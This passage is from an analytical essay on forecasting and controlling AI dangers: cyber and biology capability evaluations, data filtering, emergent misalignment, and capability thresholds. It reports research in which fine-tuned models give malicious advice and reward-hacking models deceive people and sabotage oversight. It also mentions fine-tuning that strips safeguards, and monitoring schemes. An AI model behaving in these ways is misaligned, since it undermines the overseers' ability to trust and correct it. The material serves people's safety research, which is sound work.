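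AISI therefore says that the two models may be an isolated break from the earlier trend or the start of faster growth, and that it is "too early to tell". That seems right with only two results, both at the edge of what the tasks can measure. AISI also says that its evidence doesn't show when AI will reach any particular capability threshold. A developer needs that forecast for step 3.

### The 32-step test

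Single tasks don't show whether a model can carry out a whole attack, so AISI also built a simulated corporate network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never finished.

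The rise from 16 steps to 22 is a respectable improvement, but completing three attacks in ten, when none were completed before, is a qualitative change, much as we would expect from the earlier multi-step calculation. A newer version of Mythos Preview, which AISI received later, finished the 32-step test in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second simulated network, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 finished the 32-step test in 3 of 10.

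With only ten attempts, the newer version of Mythos Preview would do at least this much better by chance nearly a fifth of the time, even if the two versions were equally good. Its completions of the second network are better evidence that it had improved. AISI points out that such gains don't require a new model release, so a developer who tests an early version and ships a later one may release something its tests never covered.

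Measuring partial success, as Ng advised, provided some warning here. AISI counted steps, so anyone could see that Opus 4.6 was getting halfway through the attack. But Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February and announced Mythos Preview in April, so people had at most about two months' warning.

The choice of test also affects how big the advance looks. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* notes that Mythos Preview scored much like its competitors on AISI's isolated tasks, completing over 85 per cent of tasks at the second-easiest level. It clearly outperformed them only when it had to carry out a long sequence of steps. A forecaster who followed only the isolated tasks would have concluded that little had changed.

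There are grounds for reassurance in these results. The simulated networks had no defenders, and the model started with access to the network and wasn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, poorly defended systems on its own, but AISI can't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Companies can use the same skill to find and fix their own flaws before attackers do. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit most in the long run, though they think attackers may have the advantage for a while.

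### Was the average on trend?

In May 2026 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of excitement about LLMs, argued in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that people were overreacting to Mythos Preview. He objected that METR's estimate of the model's time horizon covers only software tasks and requires success only half the time. Relying on a graph by the writer Ramez Naam, he wrote that the model was "not actually far off trend" on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broader measure in which Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into a single number.

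Marcus's objection to the 50 per cent success rate is weaker against AISI, which required 80 per cent and found that the model completed AISI's longest tasks every time. But Marcus may well be right about the index, and AISI may also be right about cyber, because an average can hide a large gain in one area. A simplified index might give equal weight to 40 benchmarks, two of which test cyber skills. If a new model scored 20 points above trend on those two and exactly on trend on the other 38, the index would be only one point above trend, which nobody would notice.

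Marcus also gives a reason to expect cyber abilities to improve faster than average. He thinks much of the recent progress comes from tools such as code interpreters and automatic checking, which help most in coding and mathematics, where a program can verify an answer. A program can also easily check whether a cyberattack has worked. If he is right, the dangerous abilities that improve faster than average will probably be those where a model can find out quickly and easily whether it has succeeded.

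The comparison is hard to make precise, however. AISI measures cyber ability in minutes, a figure that doubles at intervals, while Epoch's index is in points, like IQ. The size of a point depends on how the statisticians build the scale, so one result can't meaningfully be subtracted from the other. "On trend" and "above trend" only compare a model with earlier results on the same measure, and the two sets of results may start at different dates.

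One way around this is to measure how many months early a model arrived. As an invented example, suppose a model's time horizon is four times what the trend predicts. If time horizons double every 4.7 months, the model is two doublings, or 9.4 months, ahead of schedule. If it also scores one point above the trend on an index that normally rises by a point a month, it is one month ahead on that measure. AISI can't calculate the real figure for cyber because Mythos Preview is too close to the limit of what AISI's tasks can measure.

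AISI makes a closer comparison using METR's data on software tasks, also at 80 per cent success. It calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months without Mythos Preview and 4 months with it. Cyber and general software skill had therefore been growing at much the same rate, as dual use would suggest, and Mythos Preview barely changed the software trend. But adding one model rarely changes a fitted line much, so the small change is only weak evidence that cyber ability began to grow faster than software ability.

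The average may not have stayed on trend either. According to Rathod (2026), a secondary account, recent progress on Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as steep as before, depending on where one places the break between the two periods. The result is even less certain because most benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview. In the model's system card, a document on its abilities and risks, Anthropic (2026) described a "striking leap" over Opus 4.6 on many benchmarks.

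The case is therefore a plausible but unproven example of one ability rising above trend while the average stayed on trend. It weakens step 3 either way, because if the average stayed on trend, it gave no sign of the rise in cyber ability, and if the average jumped too, it was less predictable than step 2 requires. Optimists can fairly reply that people did foresee the general danger, since AISI had been watching it for three years, though nobody forecast its timing well.

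### Novices in a real laboratory

In biology, the experts' forecasts erred in the other direction. By early 2025, AI systems were beating specialists on written tests. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 did better than 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. These tests did not measure whether AI would help an untrained person do laboratory work.

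Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, used a randomised trial to test whether LLMs help novices do laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for up to 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. The participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, and nobody taught them how to do the tasks. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use LLMs and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet without LLMs. They arranged for the models to run without the usual safety classifiers, which block dangerous answers.

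The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four people with LLMs did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five people without them (6.6 per cent). The group with LLMs did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded with LLMs and 55.3 per cent without.

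Too few people finished for the main comparison to be informative, so Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks in an analysis they had not originally planned. They estimated that LLMs multiply a novice's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4. The 95 per cent credible interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, meaning that the true value has a 95 per cent probability of falling in that range if the statistical model is right. LLMs might therefore reduce the chance of success by about a quarter or more than double it. The estimated probability that they help at all was 85.5 per cent.

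Before they learned the results, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 27 per cent of the people with LLMs would complete the core tasks, and 12 per cent of those without. Both predictions were much too high, the one for LLM users by a factor of five. The forecasters expected LLMs to multiply the completion rate by 2.25, which is inside the interval. So they badly underestimated how hard the work is for any novice, but the trial doesn't rule out the relative benefit they expected from the models. The researchers calculate that if LLMs had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial with this few completions would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting the effect.

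To measure partial progress, Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps. The people with LLMs got further at 21 of them and succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner, but they had no advantage at the end. This could mean that LLMs help people start but not finish, or that eight weeks was too short for the advantage to show.

### Bad advice or unskilled hands

The trial's implications for newer models depend on why the LLMs helped so little. One possible explanation is that the work requires tacit knowledge, which people acquire by watching and practising, such as how to keep samples clean or recognise healthy cells by eye. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single LLM, which fits this explanation. If hands-on skill is the main obstacle, a model that knows more biology may not help much.

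The other explanation is that the models gave bad advice. Joe Torres, who worked on the trial, said in the Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the LLMs often gave quick answers that "looked plausible but were wrong". SecureBio and RAND, two research organisations, later analysed the participants' conversations with the models. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*, they found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, and concluded that tacit knowledge wasn't the only barrier. This explanation is less comforting because developers are constantly trying to make models more accurate.

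The models' errors held participants back most in the task that involved working with DNA sequences. This work happens largely on a computer, where general coding skill helps. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* reports that LLM agents can increasingly carry out some biological design work on their own. A company trying only to build a model that codes better could therefore remove one of the obstacles in the trial, although this wouldn't help a participant who couldn't keep cells alive.

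Studies without laboratory work find much larger effects. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices difficult biology problems to solve on screen. With LLMs, the novices were 4.16 times as accurate as with the internet alone, and they beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which may make the novices look better by comparison. The study also had only 57 participants.

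More surprisingly, the models often did better alone than novices did using them. Hindustan Times reports that on one virology test, experts averaged 22 per cent, novices with LLMs 28 per cent, and the latest models alone 55 to 61 per cent. The novices left much of the models' knowledge unused. If people learn to use LLMs better, uplift could rise without any change in the models.

The UK institute's results are more worrying than the trial's. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus. This is compatible with the trial, which showed that writing a plan is much easier than carrying it out. AISI also reported that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with help from AI, which comes closer to contradicting the trial.

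### The developers' thresholds

Developers had to decide what to do before most of this evidence existed. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released new models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all increased their precautions that year. Zhang and colleagues say Anthropic did so partly because novices in its own trials did notably better on tasks related to acquiring such weapons with help from Claude Opus 4 and an earlier model.

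"Could not rule out" is a weak finding because it means that tests failed to show a model was harmless. A company can reach it without any evidence that a novice could finish a weapon. The laboratory trial included Opus 4 and other models from the same period, so the optimists have a fair point that the precautions seem to have come before the danger for untrained people working alone. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* adds that there is no public evidence of an AI agent starting a biological weapons project by itself.

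Anthropic's higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons, called CB-2, covers help with new and catastrophic weapons. According to *Claude Mythos Preview System Card의 한국어 종합 해설*, a Korean commentary on the system card by ziozzang, Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview had not crossed this threshold. The company cited the model's limits in open-ended scientific reasoning, strategic judgement and choosing between hypotheses. But it found the model very good at combining published research and helping with detailed procedures, which could greatly amplify what experts can already do.

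The novice trial has no bearing on that judgement. A trained biologist can recognise a wrong answer, ask a better question and do the bench work, so the obstacles that stopped most of the participants would matter much less. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. In one respect, though, the trial was easier than a real attempt, because the participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory.

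The trial also cannot show how much a 2026 model would help a novice. Participants spent most of their time with models from the first half of 2025 and did not have access to GPT-5 until August. Researchers could forecast the effect of newer models if anyone knew how laboratory uplift grows as models improve, but a single trial cannot measure that growth.

Another trial would provide a second data point. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters expected that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. Such a warning would come slowly, since the first trial ended on 22 August 2025 and Hong and colleagues published it on 18 February 2026, seven weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

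## Controlling a model by choosing its examples

Step 4 is the claim that developers can control a danger they have foreseen. The most direct way would be through the training data. If a model's abilities and values come from its examples, a developer can leave out virology so that the model can't help with viruses, and include examples of decent behavior so that it behaves decently. Researchers have had more success limiting abilities than shaping values.

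### The case for easy control

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope made the optimists' case in their 2023 essay "AI is easy to control", and put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1 per cent. Their main comparison, quoted by Steven Byrnes in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023), is with raising a child. Parents can't see or edit a child's brain, so they rely on rewards, punishments and good examples, and most children still turn out reasonably kind. Developers have much better tools. They choose everything the model reads, and they can inspect every weight and use an algorithm to calculate the changes that will produce the behaviour they want. They can also test the model in any number of simulated situations and reset its memory each time.

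Belrose and Pope think these tools would work even against a model that was secretly planning to kill people. They argue that training would tend to dismantle the parts of the network that did this planning, because those parts could be improving the model's score instead.

They also expect a model to pick up good values easily. Mikhail Samin (2023), in *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"*, quotes their reasoning that nearly everyone in a society understands its values and children learn them within a few years, so the values can't be very complex. They argue that a model that learns morality first will want to help people keep it moral as it becomes more powerful. In an online comment, Belrose adds that people produce almost all the training data, which is therefore "dripping with human values and concepts".

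Sam Marks, a researcher who replied to the essay, agrees that developers have more access to a neural network than anyone has to a person, and more control over its training. Byrnes agrees that they can read and adjust every weight, but points out that it might take decades to explain satisfactorily why a model answers "apple" instead of "banana". Developers can therefore train a model to give a particular answer without knowing what else they have changed.

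The claim about values is more doubtful. Samin objects that knowing what people value is different from caring about it. A con artist, for example, has to understand honesty. Training adjusts whatever affects the score, and a model that behaves well because it cares could get the same score as one that behaves well because it wants to pass. Belrose and Pope reply to a version of this worry in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They reject the inference that training is likely to produce a scheming model because such a model could have so many different goals. They are right that the number of goals somebody can imagine is a poor guide to which goals training will produce.

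A video-game experiment by Langosco and colleagues shows the problem on a small scale. They trained a system to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand edge of the level, and it learned to go right instead. Either behaviour worked equally well in the training games. Putting the coin somewhere else in a couple of per cent of the games fixed the problem. This supports Belrose and Pope's view that data give developers a great deal of control, although somebody first had to think of moving the coin.

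Belrose accepts that this is the main question. She says developers can clearly steer a model's behaviour in training, and the remaining question is whether that behaviour generalises to new situations. She thinks the evidence from LLMs strongly suggests that it will.

In the essay, Belrose and Pope don't count jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its developer's rules, as evidence that AI is hard to control, because a jailbreak is itself a way of controlling the model. Marks replies that a developer who wanted the model never to produce racist text has failed if a user can easily make it do so. Both are right, but protecting the public from misuse requires control in Marks's sense, where the developer can limit what users get the model to do.

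### Systems that keep learning

Byrnes mainly objects that the essay treats facts about current LLMs as evidence about all future AI. He finds many of its optimistic claims plausible for systems trained like today's LLMs, and many pessimistic ones plausible too. But he expects the most powerful systems to work more like brains, which keep changing as they think. A person can lie in bed and work out something new about string theory. Nobody gave them an example of the idea, so controlling what they saw and heard wouldn't have controlled what they thought of.

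Such a system would also be harder to test. An LLM's weights normally stay the same while people use it, so a developer can test the same model that the public will get. If a system's weights change whenever it reads something new, earlier test results may no longer apply.

Belrose answers that her arguments don't depend on AI resembling an LLM, as long as developers can directly optimise its network. They can let the system learn in different environments as part of their tests. They can also cut its reasoning short, make it explain itself in human language, or return it to an earlier state. She accepts that continual learning is less stable, but says the instability would damage the system's abilities too. A critic would have to explain why it would damage good behaviour much more than abilities, and why nobody would notice during testing.

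Another commenter, Kaj Sotala, thinks Byrnes overstates the problem. He argues that if somebody had studied him for a year with access to his thoughts, their predictions about him wouldn't become worthless when he read a newspaper. Byrnes agrees that the newspaper probably wouldn't spoil the predictions, but he thinks the right comparison is with how a person's values change over years. He imagines AI systems working like company founders, who keep learning and need combinations of knowledge that nobody could have prepared for them. No standard test could cover all the jobs in which such systems would keep learning.

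Belrose's answer works well for a developer watching one system. Restoring an earlier state only helps if somebody notices that the system has changed for the worse. Noticing would be much harder with a million copies, each learning a different job.

Byrnes's objection is a reason to be cautious about applying the argument to a new design, such as an LLM with added open-ended reinforcement learning in the real world. It doesn't show that current LLMs are hard to control.

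### Leaving out dangerous knowledge

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the simplest kind of control through data. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch and removed text related to biological weapons from the training data of some of them. They reasoned that an attacker would find it much harder to get knowledge from a model that had never learned it.

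The text was filtered in up to two stages. First, a program searched each document for terms on a blocklist, such as "pathogen", that another LLM had compiled from 24,453 documents on dual-use biology. More than 90 per cent of the training documents contained fewer than two of these terms and were kept without further checks. In the second stage, a small language model trained partly on examples labelled by experts classified the remaining documents. The strictest filter skipped this stage and removed every document the blocklist had flagged, which was 8.42 per cent of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36 per cent in a shorter final phase. Using the second stage in the final phase reduced the share removed to 4.96 per cent, because the small model classified nearly half of the flagged documents as harmless. The two-stage filter used less than 1 per cent of the computing power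 needed for training.

The team gave the models a public multiple-choice test of biology related to weapons. Someone who always picks the longest answer gets 46 per cent, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed questions that three other LLMs could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no apparent loss of general ability on tests of common sense, reading and knowledge outside biology.

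The filtered models also resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further. Developers usually make a finished model safer with additional training, but attackers can undo this within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, probably because the model still contains the knowledge. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology, more than ten times as long as models with the existing safeguards tested. One of these safeguards, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous topics. Even fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia text quickly disabled it, but the same text did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

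The protection largely disappears when someone supplies the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract. We would expect this if a model extends patterns selected by its prompt, because the filter removed facts but left the ability to use new ones. Adding circuit breaking made the models much worse at using the abstracts, but no combination of defences worked when the team fine-tuned the model and also gave it the abstract.

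O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right paper could simply read it, so the model may add little. This is convincing for a single fact but less so for a model that can combine twenty papers into a procedure. Such a model may need only a search tool to find the papers.

The team also tried to make the models more ignorant by training them on false biology. They had an LLM rewrite the dangerous documents with errors, then mixed the results into the final phase of training. The false documents often increased the filtered models' scores. The team suspects the documents made the models familiar enough with biology to exploit shortcuts in the tests. Although the team created the examples for a specific purpose, the models learned something else from them.

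These were small models, and even the unfiltered one scored only about 50 per cent on the public test, not much more than picking the longest answer would. The test also measures factual knowledge, not the ability to plan or carry out laboratory work. By August 2025, several leading developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had mentioned filtering their training data. According to O'Brien and colleagues, none had given precise details of what they removed or how well it worked.

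Filtering should also work better for some dangers than for others. Detailed knowledge of a dangerous virus appears in a limited number of documents, and most users don't need it. But if Claude Mythos Preview became good at hacking largely by getting better at ordinary programming, as Anthropic's account suggests, a developer can't filter out the examples behind that skill without also removing the model's ability to program.

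### Narrow training that spreads

Filtering depends on knowing what the model will learn from a document. In early 2025, Betley and colleagues found a case where almost nobody would have guessed what the model learned. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's models, on 6,000 requests for help with Python programming, each paired with code that contained a security flaw. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but also began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, where "emergent" means that the bad behaviour spreads unexpectedly far beyond the training examples, not that it appears only in larger models.

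*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that neither secure code nor insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes had this effect. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out that the insecure and educational examples contained nearly identical text and differed mainly in the intention they implied. A developer who checked only the code would have found the same flaws in both sets and couldn't have told which one would produce a malicious model.

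In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment at OpenAI with bad advice on health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and other subjects. They counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed an intention to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical. Every set of bad advice caused broad misalignment, and none of the matching sets of good advice did. When a user asked for ten ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

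Subtly wrong advice had slightly more effect than obviously wrong advice, and it is harder for a developer to find. The model became mildly misaligned even when only a quarter of the health examples were wrong. For code, this happened when three quarters of the examples were insecure.

The bad examples came from LLMs that researchers had prompted to give wrong answers, so the new models might have inherited the tendencies of the models that wrote them. Wang and colleagues tested this by using reinforcement learning to reward OpenAI's o3-mini for its own inaccurate answers, without giving it any bad answers to copy. It still became broadly misaligned. A reward carries much less information than a written answer, so they concluded that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already contains some representation of it.

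The size of the effect varies widely. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) fine-tuned an open model with 7 billion parameters on bad advice about cars, careers or education. More than 40 per cent of its answers were then misaligned, whereas over 95 per cent had been aligned before. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes six models trained on bad advice mixed with ordinary conversations, only one of which showed significant misalignment, at 18 per cent. Some of this variation comes from the questions that researchers choose, since a misaligned model gives bad answers to some questions much more often than to others. Developers therefore can't judge how dangerous a dataset is from a single percentage.

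These experiments are artificial, because no sensible company would deliberately train an assistant on 6,000 pieces of bad advice. But a company could do so by accident if it didn't check its data. Someone could also secretly add bad examples, and a filter for harmful text might miss them if they looked innocent enough.

### Learning to cheat

The same problem could arise more realistically in reinforcement learning, where the developer chooses only the tasks and the rewards. If the reward has a loophole, training can teach the model to exploit it, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a model trained to make a program pass a set of tests might learn to tamper with the tests.

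Marks raised a similar worry in his reply to Belrose and Pope. Suppose a model gets a reward whenever a person presses a thumbs-up button, and throughout training people press it exactly when they are happy. The model could come to value people's happiness or the button press, and the two goals seem about equally simple for a model that knows the button exists. Human values in the training text wouldn't determine which one it learns.

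Wang and colleagues studied models that had learned to cheat on real programming tasks. Unlike the models trained on bad advice, these scored zero on the main test of misalignment. But they were more likely to deceive people, make things up and sabotage oversight. This result worries me more than the suggestion to rob a bank, which a developer would notice at once.

Cheating in training, known as reward hacking, may also lead a model to misbehave more broadly. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) lists reward hacking among the known causes of emergent misalignment. It cites a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic of reinforcement learning in production, the kind developers use for their actual products. In such a case the model has learned from examples, as step 1 requires, but it generated them itself and a faulty reward selected them.

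### What the model learned from the examples

Wang and colleagues looked for an explanation inside the network by comparing GPT-4o before and after training on bad examples. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity down into millions of separate features. One feature that became more active after the training normally responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. The original GPT-4o gave misaligned answers when the researchers strengthened this "toxic persona" feature, and the bad behaviour decreased when they weakened it in the misaligned models.

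They suggest that a model learns many characters from its original training text, including nasty ones. If a developer then trains it on bad advice, playing a nasty character makes that advice easier to predict, so training strengthens the character, including its other bad habits. If this is right, Belrose's point about human values also applies to bad values, since text written by people contains plenty of villains as well as the values of kind people.

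*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* further supports this explanation. Suppressing a small set of persona-related directions in the network's activity during the bad training reduced broad misalignment from 27.7 per cent to zero. Adding them to a model without this training raised its misalignment to as much as 45.4 per cent.

Li and colleagues think that emergent misalignment is an ordinary, predictable result of the training data, and that talk of an evil persona is misleading. They measured the distance between the original model's internal activity on each new question and its average activity on the training examples. The shorter the distance, the more harmful the model's answer to that question tended to be after the bad training. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, where −1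 would mean that harmfulness always fell as distance grew. Models that were only told to act evil showed no consistent pattern, so the training hadn't simply made the other models evil everywhere. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that a model's internal activity before the narrow training could predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards.

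This helps with step 4 because a developer could in principle check where a dataset's influence would spread before training on it. But the correlation makes the forecasts look more precise than they are. Li and colleagues averaged the scores of up to 20 questions at a time before calculating it, which removes much of the variation between individual questions, and they reported the result from the layer of the network where the method worked best. Distance also can't be used to tell whether a dataset is bad, only which questions a bad one will affect most, since the insecure and educational code differed mainly in why the user wanted it.

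Small changes in presentation can matter as much as the content. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as computer code that contained the same errors, and turned insecure code into ordinary requests for advice. Across their experiments, the code versions caused about half as much misalignment on average. In another test, they added a few random tokens to the end of a question, which barely changed its meaning. The harmfulness of a misaligned model's answers varied by an average of 50 to 75 points on a 100-point scale, depending on which tokens they added. Distance from the training data didn't reliably predict these changes, though a more complex method had moderate success.

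The disagreement about causes has practical consequences. In an experiment by Li and colleagues, a model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48 per cent of the time. Removing a "misalignment direction" found in that model's own activity cut the rate to 1.30 per cent. Removing the direction found in a model trained on insecure code instead raised it to 15.28 per cent. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes three competing explanations: a hidden persona, the intention that the data imply, and properties of the training process. It leaves the question open, so developers are still choosing remedies without an agreed explanation of the cause.

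### Repairing the damage

The same sensitivity to examples also makes the known cases easy to repair. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on about 120 examples of secure code. This reduced its misalignment to 0.1 per cent, and a similar amount of good health advice reduced it to 0.5 per cent. In *Activation Oracles*, mixing ordinary conversations into the bad data seems to have prevented most of the problem. Belrose and Pope could fairly say that a model that can be repaired with only 120 good examples is easy to control.

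The repair was incomplete. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of bad behaviour remained slightly above their original levels. The model retrained on health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Its answers to general questions had improved more than its coding, where the problem began. Li and colleagues also cite Dubiński and colleagues, who warn that common remedies can hide emergent misalignment until a particular context triggers it.

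Looking inside the model may give an earlier warning. In the mixed-data experiments, the toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5 per cent of the examples were bad, while the model still scored zero on the misalignment test. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat but scored zero on the test. But Wang and colleagues found the feature by studying models they already knew were misaligned, and they say it is unclear how well the method would reveal misbehaviour that nobody was looking for.

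## Whether a warning leads to action

Suppose a developer learns from an accurate forecast that its models will soon be able to break into well-defended computer networks. Step 4 still requires someone to build safeguards before such a model exists, or to delay the model until the safeguards are ready. Whether anyone does depends on how early the warning comes and how much a delay would cost.

### Thresholds, precursors and buffers

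AI companies publish safety frameworks that set capability thresholds. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for each of three kinds of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the "High" level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the "Critical" level could open up new routes to severe harm, so OpenAI also needs safeguards during development.

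OpenAI tracks a danger in this way only if the danger meets five criteria, including that it can be measured. This is sensible, since a threshold is useless without a test, but it means that abilities nobody knows how to test get no threshold. In April 2025 these included the abilities that matter most for loss of control: working independently for long periods, deliberately underperforming on tests and undermining safeguards. OpenAI put them in a separate group for further research.

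Safeguards take time to build, so companies look for precursors, which are weaker abilities they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. For example, a model might learn to find software flaws before it can exploit them. The gap between the precursor and the dangerous ability is called a safety buffer. If a model shows no precursor, the developer assumes it can safely train a somewhat more capable model before testing again.

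Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, report that the first frameworks from Anthropic and Google DeepMind discussed such a buffer explicitly. OpenAI's first framework and a later version of Anthropic's depended on one implicitly. The two researchers, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, consider three cases:

- The precursor appears early, a test detects it, and the developer has time to add safeguards. This is what the frameworks are designed for.
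- The precursor appears before the danger, but the gap is smaller than expected, and the danger arrives before the next test.
- The precursor appears at the same time as the danger or doesn't appear at all, so there is no warning however often the developer tests.

More frequent testing helps when the gap is small, but only if there is an intermediate model to test. One Anthropic model produced 2 working attacks on Firefox and the next produced 181, so a warning set to trigger at 50 would have done so only once the stronger model existed.

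A precursor and a danger can appear at the same time if they have the same cause, such as a better way of using an existing model. Barnett and Thiergart describe a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5 per cent of a set of memory flaws in software. Other researchers then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software through which a model uses tools and works in steps. It exploited 71 per cent of the flaws on a single attempt and all of them with repeated attempts. A developer that tested the model only after training it would have missed this change.

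Barnett and Thiergart don't estimate how often each case occurs, and their examples show only that a buffer can fail. They also accept that the developer can still prevent misuse by testing the finished model thoroughly and deciding not to release it. That may be too late if the model escapes control during training or internal use.

### How long a warning lasts

When a buffer does exist, its length in months is easy to calculate. Suppose an ability doubles every d months, and the developer sets an alarm to sound when a model reaches 1/b of the dangerous level. The ability then has to grow by a factor of b before it becomes dangerous. If the warning lasts W months, 2^(W/d) = b, and so

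W = d × log2(b)

If a model becomes dangerous when it can do 40-hour tasks, setting the alarm at 10 hours gives b = 4. The task length then has to double twice to reach the dangerous level, which takes eight months if it doubles every four months. The last column of the table assumes the developer tests only every three months and shows the shortest possible warning, which occurs when the model passes the alarm level just after a test.

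| Alarm level | Doubling time | Warning | Shortest warning with tests every three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the dangerous level (b = 2) | 4 months | 4 months | 1 month |
| Half the dangerous level (b = 2) | 7 months | 7 months | 4 months |
| A quarter of the dangerous level (b = 4) | 4 months | 8 months | 5 months |
| A quarter of the dangerous level (b = 4) | 7 months | 14 months | 11 months |

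The calculation assumes that the ability grows at a steady rate, that the test measures the ability that would do the damage, and that the developer knows which level is dangerous. If a model is dangerous at half the level the developer assumed, the warning is shorter by one doubling time, so an alarm set at half the assumed level gives no warning.

A warning also leaves less time to prepare if capabilities grow faster than expected. A company that set its alarm at a quarter of the dangerous level, two doublings away, would plan for 14 months of preparation if it expected capabilities to double every seven months. It would get only eight if they doubled every four. AISI revised its estimate of the doubling time for cyber capabilities from 8 months to 4.7, which would cut the warning from the same alarm from 16 months to just over nine.

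Developers can get more warning by setting the alarm lower. To get a year of warning, a developer needs an alarm at about 30 per cent of the dangerous level if the ability doubles every seven months, and at 12.5 per cent if it doubles every four months. Barnett and Thiergart recommend conservative limits of this kind, with a commitment to stop when a model reaches them. But an alarm at 12.5 per cent of the dangerous level will go off for models that are still fairly harmless, and a company that has to stop for a harmless model has a strong incentive to decide that the test was wrong. Barnett and Thiergart warn of this pressure, and of quick, incomplete fixes.

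### From High to Critical in seven months

OpenAI's cyber thresholds are a real example. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity when it released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, and called this a precaution. On 7 August, it determined that its unreleased Astra model might be Critical, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It confirmed the Critical designation in *Path to Astra* on 1 September, a little under seven months after the High designation.

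The threshold affected the release. OpenAI began giving GPT-6 Astra to selected organisations on 3 September, before offering it more widely. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI said only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber abilities. A defender of step 4 can fairly cite this as a case in which a company named a danger in advance, tested for it and limited access when a model reached the threshold.

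OpenAI was less prepared internally. Its framework requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model, but in mid-August, six months after the High designation, OpenAI was still holding back a significant number of Astra workloads because their computing environments didn't meet its new security standards. Outsiders can't tell whether six months was too little time or whether OpenAI could have started the work sooner.

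The company was also rewriting the framework, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The measures that OpenAI announced at the time made its work slower and more expensive, although changing the rules just as a model reaches them looks suspicious. One of these measures is a monitoring system that checks a model's internal activity at every token it produces. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The system adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing cost of whatever it monitors.

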